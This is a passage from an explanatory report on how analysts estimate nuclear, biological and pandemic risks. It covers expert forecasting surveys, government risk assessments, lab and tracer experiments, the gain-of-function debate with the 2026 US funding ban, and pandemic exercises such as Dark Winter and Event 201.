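| **Nuclear terrorism** | | |
| Graham Allison, Harvard political scientist, 2004 | More likely than not, in America | Over 50 per cent |
| William Perry, former US defence secretary, 2004 | Even chance within a decade | 50 per cent |
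| David Albright, physicist and weapons analyst, 2005 | Less than 1 per cent in ten years | Under 1 per cent |
| Matthew Bunn, Harvard nuclear security researcher, 2007 | 29 per cent within a decade | 29 per cent |
| Richard Garwin, physicist and weapons designer, 2007 | 10 to 20 per cent a year, in a US or European city | 65 to 89 per cent |
| John Mueller, Ohio State political scientist, 2008 | Less than one in a million per attempt | Depends on the number of attempts |

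Scouras notes that people who rely on intuition tend to say either 1 per cent or 50 per cent, which suggests that intuition gives only rough estimates. Some estimates are now old enough to compare with events. If Garwin's estimate of 20 per cent a year had been right, the chance of no attack in the following 19 years would have been only about 1 per cent, so his figure was almost certainly too high as an average for the period. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of no attack would have been about 14 per cent, which is less conclusive.

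The volume also criticises two better-known measures. In 2005 the office of US senator Richard Lugar asked 79 security specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, but the published report highlighted the average, 29 per cent, without showing how much the answers varied. The Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to show how close the world is to catastrophe, has no defined scale. It also misses short crises, such as the Cuban missile crisis, which happened during a period when the clock showed the danger receding.

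### Surveys and forecasting studies

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group, ran the largest survey of specialists so far, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024). It asked 110 nuclear experts, 41 "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting political events) and 401 members of the public to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The table compares the results with those of earlier surveys, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 1997 survey and a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity.

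| Survey | Event | Median forecast | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock, 1997 | Nuclear weapons used in combat by 2047 | 11 experts: 29 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| Lugar, 2005 | Nuclear attack within ten years | 79 specialists: 20 per cent | 2.2 per cent |
| Tournament, 2022 | Nuclear weapons kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 12 experts: 8 per cent | 0.11 per cent |
| | | 88 superforecasters: 4 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
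| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | More than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 110 experts: 5 per cent | 0.24 per cent |
| | | 41 superforecasters: 1 per cent | 0.05 per cent |
| | | 401 members of the public: 10 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

The medians do not show how widely the experts disagreed. The middle half of the experts in the 2024 study gave answers from 1 to 18.5 per cent. Most of the evidence for the superforecasters' skill comes from questions resolved within six months, so it gives only limited support for preferring their forecasts on a question that runs to 2045. Because the main forecast cannot be scored before then, Williams and colleagues also scored participants on how well they guessed the experts' median answers. This score measures knowledge of expert opinion, which may be wrong.

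The more useful results come from questions about what would change the risk. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would multiply the risk of catastrophe by about 2.3. For someone who accepts both figures and starts from a 5 per cent risk, the risk is 11.5 per cent if China invades. The risk *x* if it does not then follows from

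0.05 = 0.25 × 0.115 + 0.75 × x, so x ≈ 0.028

About a third of the participants broke this rule of averaging at least once or contradicted their own written reasons, and the researchers dropped those answers. The median expert also thought a secure communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk by 25 per cent. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, which announces a Harvard seminar on a later version of the study, adds that participants saw less value in a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

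Experts do not necessarily agree more when the questions are narrower. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a study by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, collected estimates from 36 specialists and forecasters in three workshops. Participants read about invented crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China, each starting with 25 deaths. They then estimated the chance of escalation from one threshold to the next, through five further thresholds ending with a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, their estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude.

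Participants' estimates differ partly because the probabilities of the five steps are multiplied together. Someone who gives each step a 10 per cent chance gets 10⁻⁵ for the whole path, while someone who gives each step 1 per cent gets 10⁻¹⁰, although both probabilities could be described as "unlikely". Participants also disagreed about which sequence of steps an all-out war would follow. They were typically 70 to 75 per cent sure of their answers, but for every crisis they named, between them, at least five different sequences as the most likely.

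Participants agreed more about where prevention would do the most good. Their figures implied a 40 to 45 per cent chance that an adversary who put nuclear forces on alert would do so before 100 more people had died. The study therefore suggests working to prevent early alerts, which have happened often enough for analysts to study. Preventing the steps after the first nuclear explosion would in theory do even more good, but participants struggled to think of ways to do it.

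### Nuclear terrorism

Bunn's model multiplies the number of groups that want a bomb by how often each one tries to get the material, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the chance that the group can then build, deliver and detonate a weapon:

yearly risk ≈ groups × attempts per group × chance of getting the material × chance of using it

Terrorists could get nuclear material through theft by outsiders or insiders, on the black market or from a friendly government. Bunn's inputs gave a 29 per cent probability of nuclear terrorism over a decade, or about 3.4 per cent a year. These inputs were largely judgements, but halving the chance of getting the material halves the yearly risk whatever the other inputs are.

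The National Academies committee found in 2023 that researchers have agreed for decades on the importance of fissile material, because terrorists would find it very hard to make their own plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In every known theft of these materials where investigators learned what happened, an insider either did it or helped. Analysts disagree more about whether governments would supply terrorists. Allison has taken seriously the possibility that North Korea might, while others think a dictator would be unlikely to hand over a nuclear weapon and risk retaliation for how terrorists used it.

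Mueller reached a far lower figure by listing about twenty tasks that terrorists would have to complete in turn. If each has an even chance of success, the chance of completing all twenty is

0.5²⁰ ≈ 1 in a million

This estimate differs from Bunn's in substance as well as in units. At one in a million per attempt, it would take some 340,000 attempts in a decade to produce Bunn's 29 per cent chance of an attack.

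Mueller's calculation is a useful corrective to accounts that understate the difficulty of making a bomb from stolen uranium. But it treats the twenty tasks as independent, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, and a group skilled enough to complete the first ten is probably good at the rest. If one group in a hundred had a 95 per cent chance at each task, it would complete all twenty 36 per cent of the time, since 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36. Even if every other group always failed, the average chance per attempt would be 0.36 per cent, more than 3,000 times Mueller's figure. The estimate therefore depends mostly on whether such a capable group exists. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both tried and failed to acquire nuclear weapons.

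### What the US government uses

In its 2023 report, the National Academies committee described nine kinds of method and concluded that each suits different questions. Game theory, for example, can model the moves of two opponents if analysts know what each wants. Order-of-magnitude estimates start with extreme upper and lower bounds on a probability and narrow them step by step. The committee also sorted the routes to nuclear war into seven classes, including escalation, accident and unauthorised launch. An analyst who overlooks a class will underestimate the total probability, and one who adds up the probabilities of all the classes may count some wars twice because the classes overlap.

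The committee, which by then included Sagan, spent its second phase asking agencies what they actually do. According to the fuller text that the National Academies released in 2024, agencies mostly analyse specific threats, weak points and budgets. The committee found few attempts to assess the overall risk of nuclear war or terrorism. One was the Homeland Security programme that had produced the bioterrorism assessments and also covers nuclear and radiological attacks. Its model leaves out insiders at nuclear facilities because other agencies deal with them, even though insiders account for the known thefts.

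The other programme was at Strategic Command, which is in charge of US nuclear forces. Its staff assess the risk that deterrence will fail for each nuclear-armed adversary and update the result daily. The commander sends the defence secretary a weekly summary, and officials briefed the president on the assessment at least twice early in the war in Ukraine. The assessment is qualitative, so it gives no probabilities. It also leaves out accidental and inadvertent launches, which Sagan and Barrett studied. The committee thought it paid too little attention to how each side would react to the other, and wanted Strategic Command to share it more widely. Other agencies had not heard of the two programmes or dismissed them.

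### Whether the numbers mislead

There is a good case for leaving out numerical estimates. Scouras complains that academics and campaigners have quoted the Lugar survey almost without criticism, and its average of 29 per cent looks like a measurement to anyone who has not seen how widely the responses varied. Williams and colleagues accept that a numerical forecast can seem more certain than the forecaster is.

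People can also misinterpret probabilities expressed in words. In 1961 American military chiefs estimated that an invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had a 30 per cent chance of success, but told President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean the odds were good. In a 2018 survey, readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20 to 80 per cent.

Leaders also act on estimates of nuclear risk, whether or not analysts approve of them. The Carnegie Endowment cites a report by the journalist Bob Woodward that in autumn 2022 American intelligence saw a 50 per cent chance of Russian nuclear use if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. This fear apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said that with nuclear weapons, even a rise in probability from 5 to 15 per cent mattered. Such concerns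 were part of the reason America was reluctant to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

Often a decision implies only a rough bound. Suppose that a communications network costs $1 billion a year and cuts the chance of a war that would kill 10 million people by a tenth. If the government values a life at $10 million, the war would cost $100 trillion, and the network is worth buying when the yearly chance *p* satisfies

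p × 0.1 × $10¹⁴ > $10⁹, so p > 10⁻⁴

A government that refused to pay would be acting as if the risk were below 0.01 per cent a year. In the 2024 study, the experts' median estimate is about 24 times that and the superforecasters' is about five times, so the disagreement between the two groups would not affect this decision.

The assumption that the network cuts the risk by a tenth affects the answer just as much, and no record exists to check it against. People disagree about whether the effects of other policies would be good or bad, and a better estimate of the total risk would not help them choose. Scouras recounts that Ronald Reagan cited the danger of nuclear war to argue for missile defences, and that Barack Obama cited the danger of a nuclear attack to argue for a world without nuclear weapons.

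## Experiments with pathogens, tracers and nuclear debris

Experiments can replace guesses with measurements for the physical quantities in models of disasters, such as how long a virus survives in air, though no laboratory can measure the chance of a war or how a terrorist will pick a target. Oak Ridge made such measurements for the fusion of nitrogen in the 1950s. More recently, US government laboratories have made them for a virus in sunlight, the air in a subway and the formation of nuclear fallout.

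### The COVID-19 virus in sunlight

The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center (NBACC), a Homeland Security laboratory in Frederick, Maryland, studies biological threats and defences against them. In early 2020, Michael Schuit's team there put the virus that causes COVID-19 into fine droplets of artificial saliva, kept them airborne in a rotating drum and shone simulated sunlight on them. *Airborne SARS-CoV-2 Is Rapidly Inactivated by Simulated Sunlight* (2020) reports that the light inactivated the virus much faster, while humidity alone had no detectable effect.

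If the same share of the remaining virus loses its infectivity every minute, the amount left after *t* minutes is

V(t) = V₀e^(−kt)

where V₀ is the starting amount and k the decay rate. A 90 per cent loss then takes ln(10)/k, or about 2.3/k minutes.

| Simulated light | Decay rate k, per minute | Time to lose 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.008 | 286 minutes |
| Late winter or early autumn | 0.121 | 19 minutes |
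| Summer | 0.306 | 8 minutes |

*On-site airborne pathogen detection for infection risk mitigation* gives all three figures, but the one for darkness is rough because its standard deviation was larger than the average. A follow-up by Dabisch, Schuit and colleagues, *The influence of temperature, humidity, and simulated sunlight*, found that heat also sped up the loss of infectivity. The review *Environmental factors involved in SARS-CoV-2 transmission* reports that on stainless steel in simulated summer sun, the virus lost 90 per cent of its infectivity every 6.8 to 12.8 minutes, depending on the strength of the ultraviolet light, but hardly any in an hour of darkness.

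Sunlight inactivates SARS-CoV-2 about ten times faster than established theories predict, according to UC Santa Barbara's *UVB Radiation Alone May Not Explain Sunlight Inactivation of SARS-CoV-2* (2021). A model that relied on those theories instead of measurements would have greatly overestimated how long the virus stays infectious outdoors.

Other laboratories found the same effect but disagreed about its size. At a French defence laboratory, Raiteux, Eschlimann and colleagues (2021), in *Inactivation of SARS-CoV-2 by Simulated Sunlight on Contaminated Surfaces*, also saw rapid inactivation, even on dirty steel. At Canada's national microbiology laboratory, simulated sunlight took 37 minutes to inactivate the virus in a laboratory culture fluid and 107 minutes in mucus, longer than Sloan, Cutts and colleagues (2021) had expected, as they report in *Simulated sunlight decreases the viability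 of SARS-CoV-2 in mucus*. The fluid around the virus evidently matters, and artificial saliva may be a poor substitute for the fluids that sick people cough out. According to *Heterogeneity of Airborne Virus Transmission in the Built Environment*, published decay rates in air across all conditions range from 0.005 to 0.6 per minute, so a 90 per cent loss could take anywhere from four minutes to nearly eight hours.

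The importance of this uncertainty depends on the model. *Factors affecting aerosol SARS-CoV-2 transmission via HVAC systems; a modeling study* averaged NBACC's decay figure for darkness with another laboratory's and assumed a loss of 0.88 per cent a minute indoors. If ventilation replaced the air in a room three times an hour, it would remove about 5 per cent of the virus a minute, and ventilation and decay together would remove about 5.88 per cent. If the virus decayed twice as fast as assumed, the steady amount in the air would be only 13 per cent lower, so a building manager should consider ventilation first.

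People at a summer picnic can still infect each other when the virus has a decay time of eight minutes, because someone a metre away breathes in the droplets within seconds. To predict infections, a modeller also needs to know how much virus people exhale and how much it takes to infect someone. The drum cannot measure either quantity.

### Gas in the subway

Emergency planners also need to know where the air will carry an agent, which is hard to predict in cities. Paul Kalb of Brookhaven National Laboratory pointed out that flags on opposite sides of a New York street can blow in opposite directions. *Brookhaven Scientists Aid in Homeland Security Field Study*, which reports his remark, also describes earlier releases of harmless gas in Manhattan, some near Madison Square Garden. The subway makes prediction harder still, because trains push air along the tunnels and stations exchange it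 with the street.

In July 2013 Brookhaven ran a much larger airflow test for the New York police, with help from Argonne and Los Alamos and a $3.4 million grant from Homeland Security. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Behind the Scenes at the Subway-Surface Air Flow Exchange (S-SAFE) Project* reports that on each of three days, some 20 scientists and collaborators and 100 student interns set out 200 air samplers and seven release units. Physics Today's *New York City to conduct urban airflow test* (2013) lists three release sites above ground and four in the subway. According to Frost's *Only a test* (2013), each release lasted half an hour, and the samplers then tracked the gas across the five boroughs.

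The gases were perfluorocarbons, which are not toxic. Ordinary air contains almost none of them, so instruments can detect tiny amounts. There are several kinds, so researchers can release a different one at each point and tell where the gas in a sample came from.

In Live Science's *NYC Performs Second Subway Airflow Test*, a Brookhaven press officer said that nobody could predict where the air would go and that the data would be used in existing computer models. Researchers test such a model by running it with the weather and trains from the day of the test and comparing its prediction for each sampler with the measurement. A common score is the share of predictions within a factor of two of the measurements. The police wanted a tested model so that they could decide in an emergency whether to evacuate people or keep them where they were.

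Three July days are a small sample of New York's weather, and a model that is accurate in summer may not be in winter. The tracer is also a gas, while some of the hazards it represents, such as germs and radioactive dust, travel as particles that settle and stick to surfaces. The gas probably spreads further than they would.

The biggest gap in the test is human behaviour. The trains ran normally, but in a real attack operators might stop them, which would change the airflow, and fleeing passengers would carry some of the agent out on their clothes. The test measured one part of an attack well, but planners still have to guess the rest or practise it in exercises.

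Detailed results would also show an attacker where a gas spreads furthest. That is a good reason not to publish them in full, though secrecy would keep outsiders from checking the models.

### Making fallout in a laboratory

A nuclear explosion vaporises the bomb and whatever is near it, and the vapour condenses into particles as the fireball cools. These particles endanger people downwind and provide evidence of what exploded. But elements condense at different temperatures, so a particle may not contain them in the proportions the bomb produced. If a grain holds its full share of uranium but only a tenth of its share of caesium, an analyst who assumes it preserves the original ratio will underestimate the caesium tenfold.

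In a 2026 study, LLNL scientists measured part of this process. They vaporised uranium, caesium and cerium (a stand-in for plutonium) in a plasma and let the vapour flow down a temperature-controlled tube. In one set-up the temperature fell steadily, while in the other the vapour stayed hot for longer and then cooled quickly. Because the flow was continuous, the team could collect particles at several points along the tube and see how they developed.

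Uranium condensed early, closely followed by cerium. Caesium condensed much later, and it mixed much more with the other elements when the vapour stayed hot for longer. Many existing fallout models leave out part of this chemistry because they treat each material mainly as if it condensed on its own.

Conditions in the tube are still very different from those in a fireball. *Generating Fallout-Like Particles by Improving an Existing Setup* (Rodriguez, 2022) reports a cooling time of about 20 milliseconds in the reactor, much shorter than in a real explosion, and describes an attempt to lengthen it. A bomb in a city would also vaporise concrete, steel and glass, and Livermore plans to try more realistic mixtures. Debris from past nuclear tests can help, but most of those tests took place in deserts and on Pacific islands.

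Better fallout models would help investigators work back from the debris to the device. Nuclear forensics, the attempt to trace nuclear material to its source, also uses radioactive decay as a clock. When a factory purifies plutonium, it removes the americium that has built up in it, and new americium then forms at a known rate. If D is the number of new atoms, P the number of parent atoms left and T the parent's half-life, the time since purification is about

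t = (T/ln 2) × ln(1 + D/P)

Plutonium-241 decays into americium with a half-life of 14.3 years, so material with one americium atom for every two remaining plutonium-241 atoms was purified about 8.4 years ago. In 2026 LLNL also announced a new way to date nuclear material, using very sensitive heat measurements at low temperature.

Investigators can compare the age and composition of nuclear material with records of known stocks. A match could narrow the source down to a country or even a plant, but only if they have a record or sample from there. It could not show whether a government handed the material over or someone stole it, so after an attack a president would also need intelligence to know whom to blame. The argument that no dictator would risk arming terrorists depends partly on forensics, since a dictator who expects to be caught has more to fear.

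The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people in the United States. The FBI traced the spores to a flask at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and blamed a scientist there, who died before any trial. In 2011 a National Academies committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from.

### Experiments that may create the danger

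If the FBI was right, the worst biological attack in modern American history came from a biodefence laboratory. Critics of biodefence research see this as a general problem, because each new laboratory gives more people access to dangerous agents and creates more chances for accidents. The objection has little force against NBACC's sunlight experiments, because the virus was already spreading everywhere and NBACC did not try to make it more dangerous.

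The case against experiments that make pathogens more transmissible is much stronger. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin announced that they had made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research.

Wendy Barclay, a virologist at Imperial College London, makes the case for such work in *Establishing a blueprint for safe biosecurity research*. She argues that most viruses that make people ill once infected only animals, and that some are many evolutionary steps from spreading among humans. If scientists know the steps, health authorities can watch for them and prepare. Barclay accepts that the research carries security risks and wants international limits on it.

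Opponents doubt that the warning would be much use. The same mutation can have different effects in different strains, and surveillance of animals is too patchy to catch most dangerous changes in time. An escape could also start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to prevent. The flu strain that spread around the world in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, and many researchers think it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

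The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby put numbers on the danger in 2014. American high-containment laboratories had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent a year. Lipsitch and Inglesby took the chance that one infected worker would start a pandemic as 5 to 60 per cent:

0.002 × (0.05 to 0.6) ≈ 0.0001 to 0.001 per laboratory-year

If a pandemic killed 20 million to 1.4 billion people, the expected toll would be between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the work. Fouchier replied that the infection rate used in this estimate came from laboratories that handled other agents with fewer precautions. He calculated that work like that in Rotterdam would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

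Fouchier had a point about the infection rate, but the answer is hard to believe as an overall risk. Ord's formula for flawed arguments shows why. Fouchier's figure is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year. If there is one chance in a thousand that the reasoning is wrong, and the risk is then at the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, the total is

3 × 10⁻¹¹ + 0.001 × 0.0001 ≈ 10⁻⁷ per year

This is some three thousand times Fouchier's estimate, though still a thousandth of the lowest figure from Lipsitch and Inglesby.

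The US government paused funding for some of this research in October 2014 and hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, to assess the risks and benefits. In its 2016 report, Gryphon mostly compared altered strains with natural ones and found that only a small share of the experiments would add much to the danger of a pandemic. Experiments that made a coronavirus or a flu strain more transmissible were among the most worrying. Gryphon judged that some benefits, such as vaccine strains that grow better, would be hard to get in other ways, but it described the benefits mostly in words, so readers could not compare them numerically with the risks.

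Gryphon also thought that too little was known about human error in biology laboratories to predict how often accidents would cause infections. Lipsitch and Fouchier disagreed most about this rate. Laboratories could collect much of the missing data by recording spills, torn gloves and missed steps.

### The American rules of 2026

Funding resumed in 2017 under a system of case-by-case review. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, replaced that system and its 2024 successor with a ban. Federal agencies may not fund work that is intended or substantially likely to produce any of seven outcomes, if the result could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, reducing a vaccine's effectiveness against it and recreating an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms,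 hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

Work that could produce one of these outcomes needs a recommendation from a new independent review body. Researchers who fail to recognise and report a banned result, even an unexpected one, can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The rules apply to universities and to government-owned laboratories run by contractors, such as Livermore. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, but making a designed pathogen in a laboratory is not.

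In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, welcomed the first explicit ban on such work. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban's broad categories would hamper responses to future outbreaks. One of the society's officers would prefer funding for safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

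The Chinese feature *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (虎嗅网, 2026) reports that even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, told the outlet's source that the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. About half of the 40 projects the government paused in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

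Some of the vagueness is unavoidable, because nobody knows the result of an experiment beforehand. The policy covers any agent, whereas earlier rules relied on lists, which are easier to follow but miss any agent not on them. Research now counts as potentially dangerous if experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of one of the outcomes the policy lists, and two universities could easily read that phrase differently. Universities risk losing five years of funding, so they have reason to turn down borderline work, including some that would help with defence.

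The ban does not cover privately funded research, and extending it would require further legislation. Agencies had 120 days, until mid-November, to explain how they would apply the policy. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps suspect projects on hold until NIH sets its own requirements. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still showed these projects as paused.

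## Exercises and wargames

Researchers use exercises and wargames to study decisions they cannot study in a laboratory, such as what a president would do in the first week of an epidemic. They invent a crisis and ask people to respond to it. In a tabletop exercise, officials or experts talk through a single unfolding story, practising decisions and looking for gaps in existing plans. In a wargame, players take opposing sides and their choices change what happens next.

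A wargame can also be an experiment if researchers run it many times and change one feature, such as the players' weapons, in some of the games. A consistent difference between the two sets of games is then probably due to that feature. A single tabletop exercise has nothing to compare its outcome with, so it can reveal a problem but not how often the problem would occur.

### Dark Winter

In June 2001 the Johns Hopkins biodefence centre, now the Center for Health Security, and three partners ran an exercise at an air force base near Washington that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. The cast list in Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter* includes Sam Nunn, a former senator, as president and James Woolsey, a former CIA director, as director of the CIA. Frank Keating played the governor of Oklahoma, the office he held at the time. Working journalists questioned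 Nunn at a mock press conference. According to the script, Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense's *Dark Winter* (2001), the players learned of events through briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips.

The story began with 3,000 people infected in three cities. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002) gives its course:

| Date in the story | US cases | Deaths | Vaccine left |
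|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December | 20 confirmed | None reported | 12 million doses |
| 15 December | 2,000 | 300 | 1.25 million doses |
| 22 December | 16,000 | 1,000 | None |

The players first offered vaccine to patients' contacts and to health and safety workers in the affected states, and reserved some for the armed forces. They often asked for facts that nobody could give them, such as where the attacks had taken place. Some wanted to seal off whole areas before they understood what that would involve. When states began to close their borders, the players argued over whether the president should take control of the National Guard. The attorney general in the game said that "this question got settled at Appomattox", where the Confederate army surrendered in 1865.

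The designers had fixed the vaccine supply in advance, so the shortage was not a finding. It did reflect a real shortage, since the government then held only about 15 million doses. Lakoff argues in *Unprepared*, a book on how health emergencies became a security issue, that no decision open to the players could have averted disaster. The quarrel over authority is better evidence, because it arose among current or former holders of senior posts. But the designers had also steered the discussion towards that problem, and one session cannot show whether another group would have settled it quickly.

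### How fast smallpox spreads

The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others. Experts in the game warned that if no more vaccine arrived and containment failed, the country could have 3 million cases and 1 million deaths. The number of cases is what three further rounds of infection would produce:

3,000 × 10³ = 3,000,000

At three infections per case, the same sum gives

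3,000 × 3³ = 81,000

which is 37 times fewer. Three was the rate that Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, used in a model developed largely at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). It was also the historical average, according to a critique by the biological weapons scholar Milton Leitenberg that the Carnegie Endowment (2006) quotes.

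Michael Lane, who once ran the CDC's smallpox eradication programme, told Scientific American in *Uncertain Threat* that smallpox patients rarely infected more than two or three people. Patients become infectious only once they have symptoms, and by then most are too ill to leave their beds. Lane called it "totally unrealistic" to assume that nobody would isolate them effectively.

Low historical figures can mislead too, because many people in past outbreaks were already immune. CIDRAP's *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* reports that researchers who tried to allow for this estimated 4 to 6 infections per patient, rising to 10 to 12 in hospitals and in poor, crowded populations. A rate of ten is therefore defensible for the first patients, because doctors might not recognise the disease and might put them on ordinary wards. It is much harder to defend for repeated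 rounds of infection once everyone knows that smallpox is spreading.

Lakoff reports that Dark Winter's designers looked at 34 European outbreaks and modelled theirs on Yugoslavia's in 1972, because its transmission rate would produce a cascading crisis. Yugoslavia stopped that outbreak within about two months through quarantine and mass vaccination. *Dark Winter and the spring of 1972* (2006) adds that the exercise ignored the social conditions in which the Yugoslav epidemic had developed.

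The designers wrote in 2002 that they had not meant their assumptions as "definitive mathematical predictors". That is a fair defence for a rehearsal, which doesn't need realistic numbers. But Donald Rumsfeld, then defence secretary, referred to the scenario several times while the government was planning real vaccinations.

The argument came back in 2009, when Barack Obama nominated Tara O'Toole, one of the exercise's main designers, to run research at the Department of Homeland Security. According to the Congressional Record's *Nomination of Tara Jeanne O'Toole to be Under Secretary* (2009), Senator Carl Levin opposed her and cited Anthony Fauci, the government's leading infectious disease scientist, who considered the assumptions "much, much worse than would have been the case". Senator Joseph Lieberman replied that the exercise had helped open the country's eyes. The Senate confirmed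 O'Toole.

### What Dark Winter changed

Vice President Dick Cheney, the homeland security chief Tom Ridge and leading members of Congress received briefings on the exercise, according to Lakoff. Tom Inglesby, another of its designers, says in Scientific American's *Two Decades of Pandemic War Games Failed to Account for Donald Trump* that such exercises, along with the attacks of 2001, encouraged Congress to act. The health department's budget for bioterrorism rose from $305 million in 2001 to $2.98 billion in 2002, according to the Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005).

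However, the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters came between the exercise and the new money, and could explain the increase on their own. The government had also ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in 2000, before Dark Winter. By March 2002 the order had grown to 209 million.

The link to the vaccination campaign is weaker still. In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers favoured vaccinating only designated response teams, which their chairman put at up to 20,000 people. In October they agreed to vaccinating about 500,000. The plan that George W. Bush announced in December went on to include up to 10 million health and emergency workers. Cheney, who had seen the briefing, reportedly wanted widespread vaccination. But Scahill's *Germ Boys and Yes Men* quotes Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, as telling the Washington Post that the briefing was dramatic, "but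 we were well on this road already".

Officials were also preparing for war with Iraq, which they suspected of holding the virus. The Institute of Medicine found little public information on how top officials had reached their decision. People connected with Dark Winter did not all favour the same policy. D. A. Henderson, who had founded the centre behind the exercise, opposed widespread vaccination as unsafe. By the end of 2004, fewer than 40,000 civilians had accepted the vaccine, according to the National Academies, the institute's parent body. The Institute of Medicine attributed the poor turnout partly to the government's failure to explain why the campaign was necessary.

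### Clade X and Event 201

The Johns Hopkins centre held Clade X in Washington on 15 May 2018. Its director, Inglesby, wanted to give new decision-makers in the Trump administration some experience of a pandemic, according to HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people*. The ten players were mostly former senior officials, and one was a sitting congresswoman. Margaret Hamburg played the health secretary, as she had in Dark Winter.

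Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Clade X pandemic exercise highlights policies needed* (2018) describes an exercise scenario in which a group that wants to reduce the human population releases an engineered respiratory virus. The virus kills 150 million people within a year, 15 million of them in the United States. Half of those infected have few or no symptoms, so travel bans fail. Hospitals run short of supplies, federal and state leaders contradict each other, and a vaccine takes more than 20 months.

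The centre drew six recommendations from Clade X, including developing the ability to make new vaccines within months and strengthening the public health system. Accounts of the exercise do not link it to the years of earlier research or the enormous emergency funding that drug companies relied on to produce COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. Donald Trump dismantled the White House office responsible for pandemic preparedness in the same year as the exercise. CSIS's *Clade X Pandemic Simulation Exercise* describes the clearest direct result, a repeat of the exercise with current and former members of Congress among the players.

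Event 201 followed in New York in October 2019. The centre ran it with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation, and the 15 players came from business as well as government and public health. In the scenario, a coronavirus spread from bats to pigs to farmers in Brazil and killed 65 million people in 18 months. The players mainly discussed how companies and governments could work together on supplies, travel, finance and false information.

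China reported the first cases of COVID-19 about two months after Event 201. The coincidence fed conspiracy theories, but a coronavirus was an obvious choice for the scenario because coronaviruses had already caused SARS and MERS. Biosecurity specialists had also run dozens of simulations and evaluations over two decades, so one was quite likely to take place shortly before a real pandemic. Event 201 had little time to change policy before the pandemic began, and Scientific American concludes that it failed to persuade policymakers to act.

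The exercises correctly anticipated leaky travel bans, equipment shortages, misinformation and a scramble for vaccines. They missed the shortage of diagnostic tests and the possibility that a White House would sideline its own public health agency. Jeremy Konyndyk of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, believes the discussions afterwards paid too much attention to vaccines and too little to the "middle game" of testing people, tracing their contacts and finding enough staff. In 2019 the Johns Hopkins centre also helped produce an index that ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness.

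Crimson Contagion, a 2019 exercise by the US health department, was closer to a rehearsal by the people who would have to respond to a pandemic. The report on it warned that the department had neither clear authority to lead the response nor access to the money for one. There was little time to fix this before COVID-19. Taiwan, by contrast, had held outbreak exercises every year since SARS and had recorded only seven COVID-19 deaths by August 2020. It also had experience of SARS, had rebuilt its emergency system and acted early, so nobody can say how much the exercises helped.

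### SIGNAL and the need for many games

Experiments need far more games than anyone can run with former cabinet members. Suppose that a new weapon raises the share of games with nuclear use from 20 to 40 per cent. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of games needed for each version is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 0.2² ≈ 78

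where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for those two requirements. Two versions with three players in each game would take about 470 people.

That is the main reason the Project on Nuclear Gaming, a group from Sandia, Livermore and the University of California, Berkeley, built an online game called SIGNAL, which opened to the public in 2019. Three players each run an invented country on a shared map, and two of the countries have nuclear weapons. In each round the players signal what they might do and then act. They can trade, build up their economies, negotiate or attack one another.

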